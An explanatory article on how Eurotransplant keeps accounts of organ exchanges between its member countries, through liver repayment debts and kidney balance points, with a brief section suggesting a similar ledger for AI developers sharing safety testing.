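# Eurotransplant's organ obligations as a model for sharing AI safety testing

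## What does Eurotransplant do, and why does it keep accounts between countries?

Eurotransplant is a non-profit foundation in Leiden, the Netherlands, that allocates organs from deceased donors in eight European countries: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. About 139 million people live in these countries, and Eurotransplant's members include 79 transplant centres. Hospitals remove the organs, and surgeons at the centres transplant them. Eurotransplant runs the common waiting list and decides the order in which patients are offered organs.

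In 2025 the foundation allocated 7,366 organs from 2,221 deceased donors, slightly more than the 7,150 in 2024, according to preliminary figures from Eurotransplant (2026). At the end of the year, 13,686 patients were active on the waiting list. According to the *Introduction* to a thesis on Eurotransplant's liver and kidney allocation, more than a thousand people die each year while they wait. Eurotransplant keeps accounts between countries because some organs cross borders between its members, as about one in five did in 2025 (20.5 percent, or roughly 1,500 organs).

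### How an organ reaches a patient

Before there is a donor, each centre enters its patients in a central database, with their blood group, tissue type and medical data, and a profile of the donors it would accept for each patient. When a hospital reports a donor, a regional laboratory determines the donor's blood group and tissue characteristics, which go into the same database. A computer program then produces a match list for each organ, ranking patients or centres in the order in which Eurotransplant will offer them the organ.

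Eurotransplant's *Allocation*, the foundation's public description of the procedure, gives expected outcome and urgency as the two general principles for the ranking. Waiting time and the "national organ balance" also count. The balance depends on how many organs the patient's country has sent and received, not on the patient's condition.

The weight of each factor differs by organ. Livers go first to the sickest patients, ranked by a score that uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within 90 days. For kidneys, the quality of the tissue match matters more.

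A duty officer offers the organ to the centre of the first patient on the list and also informs the second patient's centre. For livers, the second centre receives a formal backup offer, which becomes the main offer if the first centre declines. The treating physicians often decline because they doubt the organ's quality, the logistics do not work out, or the patient is temporarily unfit for surgery, so the first patient on the list frequently does not get the organ. Once a physician accepts, the centre contacts the patient and agrees with the donor hospital on a time for the removal, and Eurotransplant arranges transport.

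Eurotransplant tries to place every organ before surgeons begin to remove it, so it may have only six hours from the first report. Jochmans, van Rosmalen and colleagues, in *Adult Liver Allocation in Eurotransplant*, describe what happens when a liver still has no taker two hours before the planned operation (one hour in Germany). Eurotransplant departs from the normal order and asks all centres in the country or region to name up to two candidates each within 30 minutes, then ranks those candidates. If that fails, it offers the liver first come, first served. In 2015 these two fallbacks supplied 19 percent of the livers that went to non-urgent patients. If nobody in the eight countries can use an organ, Eurotransplant contacts a sister organisation elsewhere.

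The member countries have delegated organ allocation to Eurotransplant but kept their own laws, which the match list has to follow. An ordinary liver offer names a particular patient in Germany and the Netherlands, while in Austria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia it goes to a centre, which may pick a patient lower on its own list. An organ from one member also can't always be used in another. When Jochmans and colleagues wrote, Croatia, Germany and Hungary prohibited donation after the heart has stopped and could not accept organs from such donors. These donors supplied 30 percent of the livers transplanted in Belgium and the Netherlands in 2015.

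### From tissue matching to national balances

Eurotransplant was founded to find better matches between kidney donors and patients. In the 1960s doctors noticed that kidneys transplanted between siblings did better when the siblings' leukocyte antigens matched. These markers on white blood cells help the immune system tell its own tissue from foreign tissue. The Dutch immunologist Jon van Rood expected the same to hold for kidneys from deceased donors. But strangers rarely match well, and a single hospital's waiting list is too short to offer much choice, so in 1967 twelve centres in Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to pool their kidney patients. An army helicopter carried the first kidney across a border, from Leuven to Leiden.

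The case for a large pool still holds, because patients on a shorter waiting list would be less likely to get a perfect match. *Kidney allocation in Eurotransplant*, a later chapter of the same thesis, cites a finding from the 1980s that even with 10,000 people on the list, only about one patient in five can receive a perfectly matched kidney.

Austria, West Germany and Switzerland had joined by 1971, though Switzerland later withdrew. East Germany followed in 1991, Slovenia in 1999, Croatia in 2007 and Hungary in 2013. The foundation also expanded to livers in the 1970s, then to hearts, pancreases and lungs, and finally to intestines in 1999.

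Meanwhile, doctors had begun to doubt that tissue matching deserved so much weight. Many patients with poorly matched kidneys did well, and a new drug against rejection improved results further in the 1980s. In 1988 Eurotransplant loosened its rules. Centres had to exchange a kidney only if a patient elsewhere matched it perfectly or had antibodies against most donors. Otherwise the centre that procured the kidney could give it to someone on its own list, if the blood group was compatible and the tissue match met a minimum standard.

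When Eurotransplant reviewed these rules in the 1990s, it found that one patient in ten consistently waited more than five years and that people with rare tissue types had a low chance of a transplant. It also found that some centres and countries procured many more kidneys than they transplanted, while others procured fewer. The *Introduction* quotes a description of the member countries' rates as "totally out of balance".

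The remedy, introduced in 1996, was a point system for kidneys. Two researchers, Wujciak and Opelz, had designed it using computer simulations. Their version considered only patients, giving points for a good match, for time spent waiting and for being hard to match. Eurotransplant added extra priority for children and a national account to balance the flow of kidneys between countries. The scheme would have worked for individual patients without the account, but Eurotransplant added it because of donation rates.

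### Why sharing by need alone would drain some countries

The table gives the number of deceased donors per million inhabitants in each member country. The later figures come from DSO's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the foundation that coordinates organ donation in Germany.

| Country | 2015, from Jochmans and colleagues | 2024, from DSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Croatia | 37.6 | 29.8 |
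| Belgium | 28.0 | 31.7 |
| Slovenia | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Austria | 22.9 | 18.4 |
| Hungary | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| Germany | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Luxembourg | 5.3 | – |

Luxembourg is too small for its donor rate to mean much. Its 2015 rate of 5.3 per million represents three donors, and DIATRA's *Transplantation* (2025), a German compilation of Eurotransplant data, lists one donor there in the first seven months of 2025 and four in the same months of 2024. Without Luxembourg, the highest rate is still about three times the lowest. Rates can also change quickly. *Transplant-Jahresbericht 2025* (Ecker-Shibamori, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Austria's rate rose from 18.1 per million in 2024 to 22.2 in 2025. Croatia's rate has fallen by about a fifth since 2015, while Germany's has stayed near the bottom throughout.

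If countries shared every organ by need and kept no accounts, patients in countries with many donors could lose much of their supply. Over the past decade, Belgium has had about 30 donors per million people a year, and Germany, with about seven times the population, has had about 10. As a rough estimate, if the two countries pooled all their donors and people in both needed organs equally often, each would have 12.5 donors per million a year. Belgian patients would lose more than half of their supply, while German patients would gain only a quarter because the Belgian organs would be spread over a much larger population.

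Registered need differs between countries. In 2015 Belgium had 35.1 people per million on the liver waiting list and Germany had 18.3. If the pool allocated livers in proportion to those registrations, Belgium would keep the livers from about 21 of its 30 donors per million, a smaller loss than if need were equal but still a large one.

Whether that loss would be unfair depends on why the rates differ. If the difference were pure luck, there would be a good case for ignoring it and treating the eight countries as one, but part of it results from countries' choices. Most members presume that a dead person consented to donation unless they had objected, whereas Germany requires consent. In 2025, missing consent was the most common reason that possible donations in Germany did not go ahead, accounting for 49 percent of such cases. Austria spends five million euros a year on a programme that,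 among other things, helps hospitals recognise and report donors. A government would probably find such spending harder to defend at home if the additional donors mostly benefited patients abroad.

Belgium's transplantation act requires Eurotransplant to guarantee a "reasonable balance" between the organs that enter the country and those that leave it. A reasonable balance does not require equal numbers. Germany imported 553 organs in 2025 and exported 320, and DSO, its organ procurement organisation, acknowledges that the country has been a net importer for years and benefits from its neighbours' higher donation rates. Eurotransplant's accounts keep such imbalances within limits but do not eliminate them.

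### Urgent patients, elective patients and two kinds of reciprocity

Countries could avoid this problem by keeping their organs at home, but this would most harm patients who cannot wait for the next suitable donor in their own country. Eurotransplant gives High Urgency (HU) status to patients in immediate danger, such as those whose liver has suddenly failed or whose new liver has failed within 14 days of the transplant. HU patients have absolute priority across all member countries, and among them the one who has held the status longest comes first. In 2015 the median wait for a liver was two days with HU status and 4.4 months for an elective transplant.

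Because such a request makes a strong claim on other countries' livers, Eurotransplant's medical staff examine every one. In doubtful cases they consult two specialists from outside the requesting country, and a third if those two disagree. A patient still waiting after 14 days gets a new review, which also covers the livers that the centre has turned down.

Elective patients need a transplant but are not in immediate danger. They receive the great majority of livers. Between 2007 and 2014, only 13 percent of liver transplants went to HU patients, and fewer than 1 percent went to the group ranked just behind them, people who needed a liver together with another organ such as a heart or lung. Livers for elective patients stay in the donor's country unless nobody there can use them. For livers, membership therefore works much like insurance, because each country keeps most of what it collects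 and can call on the others in an emergency it could not have planned for.

In return for that insurance, Eurotransplant requires countries to reciprocate, in either a hard or a soft form. Under hard reciprocity, a country that receives a liver from abroad for a high-urgency (HU) patient must offer one of the same blood group in return. Under soft reciprocity, which applies to kidneys, no country owes another a particular organ, but patients in countries that have given more kidneys than they received get extra ranking points, known as balance points. Both forms require a ledger, meaning a record of what members have given and received that affects what they are owed. Soft reciprocity corrects imbalances more slowly, which seems easier to accept for kidneys because dialysis can keep a patient with failed kidneys alive for years, while no comparable treatment exists for the liver.

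### The question for AI developers

A related problem could arise if AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, agreed to share the work of safety testing. Each could contribute computing power for running tests. Each could also grant evaluation access, which is permission for an outsider to test a model at a stated depth and for a stated time. The outsider might be a competitor or an outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. Developers could also exchange incident reports, which are records of harm, near-harm or unsafe behaviour involving an AI system. A company that opened its models and reported its failures promptly would take on the burden and give its rivals useful information, while a company that gave little could still learn from the results. Whether a debt in kind or a running balance could keep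 such an arrangement fair depends on what would count as one unit of computing power, access or reporting, and what a member in deficit would have to give up.

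## How does a country come to owe a liver, and how is the debt repaid?

In the 1990s, Eurotransplant's members had to share livers only for high-urgency (HU) patients. Otherwise, the centre that procured a liver chose a patient from its own waiting list. Since December 2006, Eurotransplant has ranked liver patients mainly by their risk of dying. It took the core of this system from the United States, which its delegates visited in 2003 and 2004. The American system did not have to balance the interests of separate countries, and de Ferrante's *Liver allocation in Eurotransplant* lists Eurotransplant's duty to repay livers as one of the main differences between the two systems.

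### What creates a debt

A country owes a liver when one of its patients receives one from another member country under international priority. This priority applies to high-urgency (HU) patients and to combined-organ patients, who need a heart, lung, pancreas or intestine as well as a liver. The receiving country must offer the sender its next available liver of the same blood group. Jochmans and colleagues call this duty an "obligation to offer", or a payback.

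In a combined transplant, the match list for one organ determines who is offered all of them. A patient who needs a heart and a liver is offered both through the heart's match list, but the patient's country must still repay the liver. Liver-kidney transplants are an exception. *Combined Organ Transplantation in Patients with Advanced Liver Disease* (Zhang, Lurje and colleagues, 2024) explains that Eurotransplant ranks those patients by their liver score, like other elective patients.

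Many livers cross a border without creating a debt. If no centre in the donor's country wants a liver, it may go to an elective patient abroad, and that patient's country owes nothing. The 10 to 15 livers a year that move from Belgium to Germany through the first-come, first-served fallback also create no debt. This seems reasonable, because a country loses little by exporting a liver that nobody at home accepted, whereas its own patients might have used a liver it exports for an urgent foreign patient.

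Eurotransplant keeps the debts separate by blood group because almost anyone can receive a group O liver, but a group AB liver suits only AB patients. Otherwise, a country could receive a group O liver and return one that few of the other country's patients could use.

The separation can also make some debts much slower to repay than others. Dutch centres transplanted about 164 livers a year between 2016 and 2019, and Slovenian centres about 25. If those numbers roughly match the livers donated in each country, and two in five donors have group A, the Netherlands would have a group A liver to offer about every six days. If one donor in twenty has group AB, Slovenia would have a group AB liver about once a year.

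### How a debt changes the match list

A debt changes the order in which Eurotransplant offers the debtor's livers, but it does not reserve a particular liver for the creditor. *A discrete event simulator for policy evaluation in deceased-donor liver allocation in Eurotransplant* (de Ferrante, de Rosner-Van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The paper describes a computer model that replays liver allocation under existing or altered rules.

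Each patient or centre on a match list has a code with seven parts. Eurotransplant sorts the codes as a dictionary sorts words, so a later part matters only if all the earlier parts are equal. The parts are, in order:

1. The tier: HU patients first, then combined-organ patients, then elective patients.
2. The layer within the tier, which differs by country and gives priority to groups such as children, patients in the donor's country, and patients in a country with a claim to a liver.
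3. The obligation rank, which decides between creditors if the donor's country owes livers to several.
4. The medical score.
5. The region, for elective patients in Germany.
6. The waiting time.
7. The date on which the patient joined the list.

Debts affect the second and third parts. Elective patients in the donor's country normally come before those abroad. If that country owes a liver of the donor's blood group, the creditor country's elective patients move ahead of them, even if the debtor's patients are sicker. HU and combined-organ patients keep their place, so it is the debtor's elective patients who may wait longer because an urgent patient in their country received a liver from abroad.

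Some patients, such as those with liver cancer, need a transplant even though their blood tests don't show a high risk of death. Member countries give these patients exception points to compensate. Each country sets its own points, which usually count only for livers from that country, but they also count when another country offers that country a liver to repay a debt.

### A Dutch liver, a Croatian claim and a Belgian recipient

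De Ferrante and colleagues print a real match list for an adult donor in the Netherlands with blood group A. At the time, the Netherlands owed Croatia a group A liver. The medical scores below run from 6 to 40, and patients score higher if they are in greater danger or have exception points.

| Rank | Who received the offer | Medical score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An HU patient in Austria | – | Declined |
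| 2 | A centre in Croatia, for any of 29 patients | – | Declined |
| 3–21 | 19 elective patients in the Netherlands | 28 down to 6 | Declined |
| 22 | An elective patient in Belgium | 35 | Accepted |

The Austrian patient came first because high-urgency (HU) status outranks any debt. Croatia came next because it was owed a liver. Its 29 patients share one line because, when another country repays Croatia, Eurotransplant offers the liver to the centre, which may choose any patient with a compatible blood group. A single refusal therefore ruled out all 29. The 19 Dutch patients came third, although the donor was Dutch, and the centres turned the liver down for all of them too.

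The Belgian patient who finally received the liver was probably the sickest elective patient listed individually. Eurotransplant's formula converts between medical scores and the risk of dying within 90 days, and a score of 35 corresponds to a risk of about 80 percent. The highest score from blood tests alone among the Dutch patients was 22, or about 15 percent. (The patient at rank 3 had a score of 28 only because of exception points.) The Belgian patient still came last because Belgium had no claim on the Netherlands and elective patients abroad rank below those at home. The scores would be different today because Eurotransplant switched to a revised formula in March 2025, according to its *Lifesaving simulations*.

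More than half of the livers transplanted in Eurotransplant countries have first been turned down for ten or more patients. A duty to deliver a liver would therefore be hard to meet, because the country that owes one cannot know whether the country it owes will want the next one. It can only give that country an early chance to accept it.

The Dutch debt would have remained open after Croatia declined the liver, although the phrase "obligation to offer" could mean that one offer is enough. According to *Allocation General* (2012), a chapter of Eurotransplant's manual for transplant professionals, Eurotransplant creates or closes an obligation as soon as a centre confirms that the liver transplant is taking place or has taken place. No Croatian patient received the Dutch liver, so Croatia would have moved up again for the next group A donor in the Netherlands. De Ferrante and colleagues also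 write that the receiving country has to keep offering livers until it has redeemed the obligation.

Under this rule, the creditor does not have to accept a poor liver as payment. Croatia could turn one down and keep its claim. The Netherlands could not choose which liver to offer, because the debt applied to the next one of the right blood group. But repayment can be slow if the creditor often declines. Until the debt is repaid, the debtor's own patients move down the list whenever a suitable donor appears, though they lose the liver only if the creditor accepts it.

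Waiting for confirmation also keeps false entries out of the accounts. A few hours after surgeons remove an organ, the duty office checks whether the receiving centre has registered the transplant, and calls the centre if it hasn't. Between 2016 and 2019, centres accepted 241 livers but then declined them before the operation, and Eurotransplant re-offered them to other patients. In 23 of these cases, the centre had accepted the liver for an HU or combined-organ patient, but it went to a patient with neither status. If any of those 23 livers had been meant for a patient abroad, an entry made at acceptance would have recorded a debt for a liver that the patient never received.

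### Linking debts

Eurotransplant transfers some debts to a third country. Suppose the Netherlands owes Belgium a group A liver, and Belgium then receives an urgent group A liver from Germany. Belgium now owes Germany a liver, and the Netherlands still owes Belgium one. Eurotransplant replaces the two debts with a single linked obligation, under which the Netherlands owes Germany. In the diagram, each arrow runs from the debtor to the creditor.

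```
Before linking:   Netherlands ---> Belgium ---> Germany
After linking:    Netherlands ----------------> Germany
```

A country's net position in a blood group is the number of livers that others owe it minus the number that it owes. Linking leaves all three positions unchanged:

| | Netherlands | Belgium | Germany | Number of debts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before linking | −1 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 | 2 |
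| After linking | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

In any chain, the country in the middle can be removed without changing anyone's total. Each debt lowers the debtor's total by one and raises the creditor's by one. The middle country owes one liver and is owed one, which cancel, so the first country can owe the last country directly. If the first and last countries are the same, that country would owe itself, so both debts disappear.

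Once Eurotransplant has linked all the debts it can, no country both owes a liver of a given blood group and is owed one. The number of remaining debts then equals the sum of the positive net positions. This is the fewest debts that could produce those positions, because each debt raises only one country's position, and only by one.

Linking also affects fewer local patients. Without it, Belgian patients would move to the top of a Dutch list and German patients to the top of a Belgian one. Two livers would cross a border for elective patients, and local patients in both countries would lose their usual priority. With linking, only one liver has to travel, and Belgian patients keep their priority for Belgian livers.

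The following invented sequence involves four countries and only group O livers. No country owes a liver at the start, and every liver goes to an HU patient.

| Step | Liver sent | New debt | Debts after linking | Net positions other than zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Belgium to Germany | Germany owes Belgium | Germany owes Belgium | Germany −1, Belgium +1 |
| 2 | Croatia to Belgium | Belgium owes Croatia | Germany owes Croatia | Germany −1, Croatia +1 |
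| 3 | Hungary to Croatia | Croatia owes Hungary | Germany owes Hungary | Germany −1, Hungary +1 |
| 4 | Germany to Hungary | Hungary owes Germany | None | None |

After the third step, Germany owes a liver to Hungary, although Hungary has never sent it one. After the fourth liver, each country has given one and received one, so no debts remain, even though no country made a repayment offer. Without linking, there would be four open debts, and elective patients in all four countries would give way to patients abroad.

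If Germany had sent the fourth liver to Belgium instead, Belgium would have taken over the debt and would now owe Hungary. A debtor can settle its debt by sending a liver for an urgent patient in any member country, not only in the country it owes. De Ferrante's *The ELAS simulator* states that a country that exports a liver under international priority settles an existing debt, if it has one.

If the HU patient in Austria on the Dutch match list had accepted the liver, an Austrian centre would have owed the Netherlands a group A liver while the Netherlands owed one to Croatia. Linking the two obligations would have made the Austrian centre owe Croatia instead, clearing the Dutch debt without the Netherlands sending Croatia a liver.

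Linking can still leave a creditor worse off, even though its net position stays the same, because it can replace a debtor that has many suitable donors with one that has few. The new debtor may also offer livers that the creditor is not allowed to use. For example, livers from donors whose hearts had stopped were common in the Netherlands but barred in Germany when Jochmans and colleagues wrote. Hungary had no such donors, so a German claim on Hungary would have lost some of its practical value if linking had turned it into a claim on the Netherlands.

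### The obligation module and how its authors checked it

The simulator's obligation module reproduces this bookkeeping. When a simulated liver crosses a border under international priority, the module creates a debt and links it if possible. When a creditor's patient receives a liver because of a debt, the module redeems that debt. For any country and blood group, it can list the open debts and how many days each has existed.

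The part of the simulator that builds match lists uses this information to work out the obligation rank. Suppose the Netherlands owes group A livers to both Croatia and Germany. Patients in Croatia and Germany come before Dutch elective patients, and the obligation rank decides which of the two countries comes first. The older debt presumably comes first, since the module supplies the age of each debt for this purpose.

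Linking is more complicated than the diagram suggests because debts have different dates. If a debt from January and a debt from June are combined, the new debt could carry either date, and the choice could decide whether its creditor comes first or second. Eurotransplant's specifications for the live system therefore include examples of how to date a linked obligation.

Austria is an exception because each transplant centre there has its own debts. One reason may be that Austrian centres choose which of their patients receives a liver. The rules published by Gesundheit Österreich (2023), the national public health institute, leave that choice to the responsible transplant surgeon. If the debts were national, one centre might have to repay a liver that another had received. But this can't be the whole explanation, since centres in Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia also choose which patient receives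 a liver, yet those countries have national debts. The Austrian arrangement also limits linking, because one Austrian centre can owe a group A liver while another has a claim to one.

De Ferrante and colleagues tested the ranking and the bookkeeping separately with unit tests, which are small programs that run the software on a case with a known answer. For the ranking, they used the real match lists of 500 randomly chosen donors from 2016 to 2019. The simulator had to produce the correct code for each entry and put the patients in exactly the same order as Eurotransplant had. For the bookkeeping, they used the examples of linking and dating in Eurotransplant's specifications. The bookkeeping tests are good evidence that the module follows the written rules, at least in the cases the examples cover.

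To check whether the simulator also produces a realistic number of repayments, the researchers ran it 200 times for the years 2016 to 2019 and compared the results with what had happened.

| Transplants, 2016–2019 | Actual | Average of the simulations | Middle 95 percent of the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HU and combined-organ patients | 931 | 942 | 905–977 |
| Patients who received a liver because of a debt | 290 | 325 | 302–354 |
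| All liver transplants | 6,418 | 6,415 | 6,398–6,432 |

The simulator came close on urgent transplants but produced about 12 percent too many repayments. The actual number was 290, below the simulated range of 302 to 354, although De Ferrante and colleagues describe the simulator as well calibrated for the number of livers placed by each route. The error may come from the statistical model that predicts whether a centre will accept an offer, rather than from the bookkeeping, since real creditors may be choosier than it predicts. The difference is large enough to matter for studies of how often debts lead to a transplant.

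Repayments accounted for 4.5 percent of all liver transplants, or about 73 a year. There were more than three times as many urgent transplants, but this doesn't mean most debts went unpaid, because many urgent patients received a liver from their own country, which creates no debt, and linking cancelled some of the debts that did arise.

### Hearts and lungs

For hearts and lungs, Eurotransplant keeps running balances between countries rather than requiring a country that receives an organ to give its next one of the same blood group to a particular creditor. According to its 2012 manual, Eurotransplant adjusts two balances for the countries involved, one for high-urgency (HU) patients and one for all patients, as soon as a transplant is confirmed. Eurotransplant's *High Urgency Herztransplantationen* (2017) shows that the balance between the donor's and the recipient's country then helps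 determine how patients are ranked for later hearts, along with medical urgency and whether the patient is a child.

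## How does the kidney system use a running balance instead of debts?

For kidneys, Eurotransplant corrects imbalances between countries with extra ranking points, called balance points, rather than with debts. These points apply in the Eurotransplant Kidney Allocation System (ETKAS), the main programme for donors under 65, which accounted for 69 percent of kidney-only transplants between 2014 and 2023.

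For each donor, ETKAS makes one match list of patients from all member countries who have the donor's blood group. Patients whose tissue type matches the donor's perfectly come first. If the donor is a child, children come next, and everyone else follows. Points decide the order only within each of these groups, so balance points cannot move a patient without a perfect match above a patient with one.

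### The formula

Eurotransplant's 2011 manual contains the basic rule. Each day, Eurotransplant takes the number of kidneys a country imported over the past 365 days and subtracts the number it exported. Every patient living in that country then receives the following points:

```
balance points = 10 x (highest balance of any country - own country's balance)
```

The weight of 10 is out of date. *The ETKidney simulator*, a paper by De Ferrante, Laguna-Goya and colleagues on a computer model of kidney allocation, gives the current weight as 30. Its formula subtracts imports from exports instead, but the points come out the same. The table applies both weights to three invented countries.

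| Country | Imports minus exports | Points per patient, weight 10 | Points per patient, weight 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 70 | 210 |
| C | −5 | 110 | 330 |

The balances add up to zero because every import is another country's export. Patients in the country that has imported the most get no points, and nobody gets negative points. Country A's balance does not affect how patients in B and C rank against each other. At the old weight, patients in C are 40 points ahead of those in B however much A has imported. All patients in a country get the same number of balance points, so the balance never changes their order within that country.

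If A now sends one kidney to C, the balances become +5, −1 and −4. The transplant changes both balances, so the gap between A and C shrinks by two kidneys. At the old weight, patients in C would have 90 points instead of 110. The correction weakens as the exporter receives kidneys in return.

### What an imbalance is worth to a patient

The kidney system adds balance points to points for medical need, waiting time and distance, so an imbalance between countries is equivalent to an exact amount of each. The last two columns below show the gap between two countries' balances that equals each factor.

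| Factor | Points | Equivalent gap, weight 10 | Equivalent gap, weight 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year on dialysis | 33.3 | 3.3 kidneys | 1.1 kidneys |
| One tissue mismatch fewer | 66.7 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Being a child | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Being hard to match | up to 100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Living in the donor's country | up to 300 | 30 | 10 |
| High-urgency (HU) status | 500 | 50 | 16.7 |

For kidneys, HU status is meant for patients about to lose access to dialysis. It gives them 500 points, not the absolute priority that liver patients with HU status have, so a large enough imbalance could in principle outweigh it.

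The weight can decide who gets a kidney. Suppose a donor in country A has two possible recipients, each with three tissue mismatches. One lives in A and has been on dialysis for six years, and the other lives in C and has been on it for three. The bonus for living in the donor's country varies between countries, so suppose A gives its residents 200 points.

| Points for | Patient in A | Patient in C |
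| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialysis | 200 | 100 |
| Tissue match | 200 | 200 |
| Living in the donor's country | 200 | 0 |
| **Total before balance points** | **600** | **300** |
| **Total with weight 10** | **600** | **410** |
| **Total with weight 30** | **600** | **630** |

At the old weight the kidney stays in A, but at the new weight it goes to a patient in C who has spent half as long on dialysis.

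Without balance points, a country short of donors would make up part of its shortage with kidneys from its neighbours. Its patients would wait longer and earn more dialysis points, which would give them priority for kidneys from countries with more donors. In April 2021, patients on the German kidney waiting list had spent an average of 5.7 years on dialysis, compared with 1.9 years in the Netherlands. That difference is worth about 127 points. At the current weight, a gap of just over four kidneys between the two countries' balances would cancel it. But the balance points disappear as the gap closes, so a country with long waits can still be a modest net importer.

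All these factors share one scale, so a reform to one can disturb the others. De Ferrante and colleagues simulated two rules that would send more kidneys from young donors to young patients by reducing a patient's total points when the donor and patient were far apart in age. The stricter rule increased the number of kidneys crossing a border by 37 percent, and the milder one by 5 percent. The stricter rule also cut the predicted number of patients who would die with a working transplant within ten years by 18 percent, compared with 11 percent for the milder rule. The researchers still expected the milder rule to be more acceptable to Eurotransplant because it kept the exchange between countries better balanced.

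The scale may also change, because Eurotransplant and its kidney advisory committee are working on a different approach to the points system, which dates from 1996.

### Which transplants count, and for how long

A kidney counts toward the balance once it has crossed a border and a patient has received it. An offer alone doesn't change the balance. This matters because about 24 percent of the kidneys that Eurotransplant offered between 2014 and 2023 never reached a patient.

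The balance also counts kidneys that cross a border outside ETKAS. Some go through a separate programme for patients with antibodies against most donors, and others go to patients who also need another organ. Combined transplants make up 7 percent of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. If a Belgian donor's heart and kidney go to one patient in Austria, Belgian kidney patients gain balance points in ETKAS.

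Under the 2011 rule, each transplant drops out of the balance after 365 days, whether or not the exporter has received anything in return. This keeps the balance from growing without limit when a country steadily imports more than it exports. Suppose a country imports 20 more kidneys than it exports every year. With the one-year window, its balance stays at +20, and patients in a country with a balance of zero have a 200-point advantage over its patients at the old weight. If imports and exports never expired, the balance would reach +100 after five years. The advantage would then be 1,000 points, twice the value of HU status, and the two countries' past imports and exports would largely decide who received a kidney.

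The window also lets a country stay in deficit indefinitely. Its patients are at a disadvantage as long as it imports more than it exports, but it never has to return the kidneys it received in earlier years. If an exporter's surplus expires before its patients benefit, the exporter gets nothing in return for those kidneys.

### Separate balances for young and old donors

A single balance treats all kidneys as equal. A country could import kidneys from 30-year-old donors, export the same number from 60-year-olds, and have a balance of zero. Kidneys from younger donors usually last longer, so the other country would lose from this trade without earning any points.

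Since April 2019, Eurotransplant has kept four balances for each country, for donors aged 0–17, 18–49, 50–64, and 65 or older. Suppose country X sends Y three kidneys from donors aged 18–49, and Y sends back three from donors aged 50–64. A single balance covering all ages, as in the old system, would be zero for both countries. With separate balances and a weight of 30, patients in X get 180 points more than patients in Y for the next kidney from a donor aged 18–49. Patients in Y get the same advantage for the next kidney from a donor aged 50–64.

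Such trades are possible because donors' ages differ between countries. Among donors whose kidneys Eurotransplant placed through its two main programmes between April 2021 and the end of 2024, 51 percent of those in Hungary were aged 18–49, compared with 27 percent in the Netherlands. In Hungary, 6 percent were 65 or older, compared with 30 percent in the Netherlands.

Splitting the balance may also explain part of the increase in its weight, which has tripled. Suppose a country has exported 12 more kidneys than it imported, spread evenly over the four age groups, so that each balance is −3. Its patients would have had a 120-point advantage for any kidney under the old system over patients in a country with balances of zero, and they have a 90-point advantage under the new one. If all 12 kidneys came from one age group, the advantage would be three times as large as before for that group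 and zero for the others.

The balance for the oldest donors seems to have little effect now. Kidneys from donors aged 65 or older go through a separate programme that gives priority to older patients near the donor. Until March 2021, if this programme could not place a kidney, Eurotransplant passed it on to ETKAS, where balance points count. It now keeps these kidneys in the senior programme, which ranks patients by location, age and time on dialysis. This matters more than it used to because the share of donors aged 65 or older rose from 11 percent in 1999 to 24 percent in 2024, according to *Kidney allocation in Eurotransplant*.

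### The second balance within Austria

Austria also keeps a balance between its regions, intended to let them benefit equally from kidneys that cross the national border. The national balance cannot do this because it gives every patient in Austria the same points, whichever region supplied the exported kidneys.

Suppose one Austrian region exports four kidneys and another imports four. Austria's national balance is zero, so the national formula doesn't correct the imbalance between the regions. Regional balances would be −4 and +4. If the same formula applied to regions at its current weight, patients in the exporting region would get 8 × 30 = 240 points more than patients in the importing one. Austria's liver debts, which belong to individual transplant centres, may serve a similar purpose.

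### How debts and balances differ

| | Liver debt | Kidney balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One liver of a given blood group | Ranking points for each kidney of net exports |
| Who repays | One debtor | All countries with a higher balance |
| Speed | The debtor's next suitable donor, if the creditor accepts the liver | Gradual, with no fixed date |
| Forgiveness | None until a transplant redeems the debt | After 365 days under the 2011 rule |
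| Quality | Same blood group, and the creditor can decline | Same donor age group |
| Patients in a country in deficit | Elective patients give way to the creditor's patients for one liver | Patients compete at a small disadvantage for many kidneys |

A kidney deficit spreads the burden over everyone on the country's waiting list, whereas a liver debt places it on whoever would have been first in line for one particular liver. Most people on the kidney list will never know whether the deficit affected them. Spreading the burden is probably easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to see.

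Balance points can also repay a country by helping it keep its own kidneys. When a donor dies in country C, patients there have an advantage over patients in A, so the kidney is less likely to leave. A liver debt doesn't help the creditor country keep its own livers, because it is settled only when the creditor receives a liver from elsewhere or when linking cancels the claim.

Neither kidney balances nor liver debts fully account for organ quality. Eurotransplant doesn't divide kidney balances by blood group, so a group O kidney sent abroad and a group AB kidney received in return cancel out if the donors were in the same age group. But ETKAS has required identical blood groups since 2010, so the country's AB patients gain from this exchange and its O patients lose. Liver debts avoid this problem but ignore the donor's age, so the creditor has to rely on its right to decline.

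### Why livers and kidneys need different accounts

Kidneys cross borders often enough for small advantages to add up. In simulations of the current rules by de Ferrante and colleagues, 19 percent of ETKAS transplants used a kidney from another country, which implies more than 300 such kidneys a year. The true share may be slightly higher, since the simulator produced 9 percent too few international transplants in a check against real data. Urgent livers are much rarer, and Eurotransplant divides the resulting debts by country and blood group, so an exporter might wait years before a few extra points changed the outcome of a liver match list.

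Chance also matters more when there are few exchanges. If 400 organs a year moved between two countries, each equally likely to go in either direction, the two totals would typically differ by about 20 through luck alone, or 5 percent of the traffic. With four organs, the typical difference would be two, or half the traffic. A balance of urgent livers would therefore be weak evidence of whether a country was contributing its share. With debts, nobody has to judge this, because each liver received must be repaid with another.

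Kidney debts would also worsen tissue matching. If a country had to offer its next group A kidney to a particular creditor country, the best available recipient there might be a poor match. Balance points let Eurotransplant wait for a well-matched donor and patient, and dialysis makes that wait possible.

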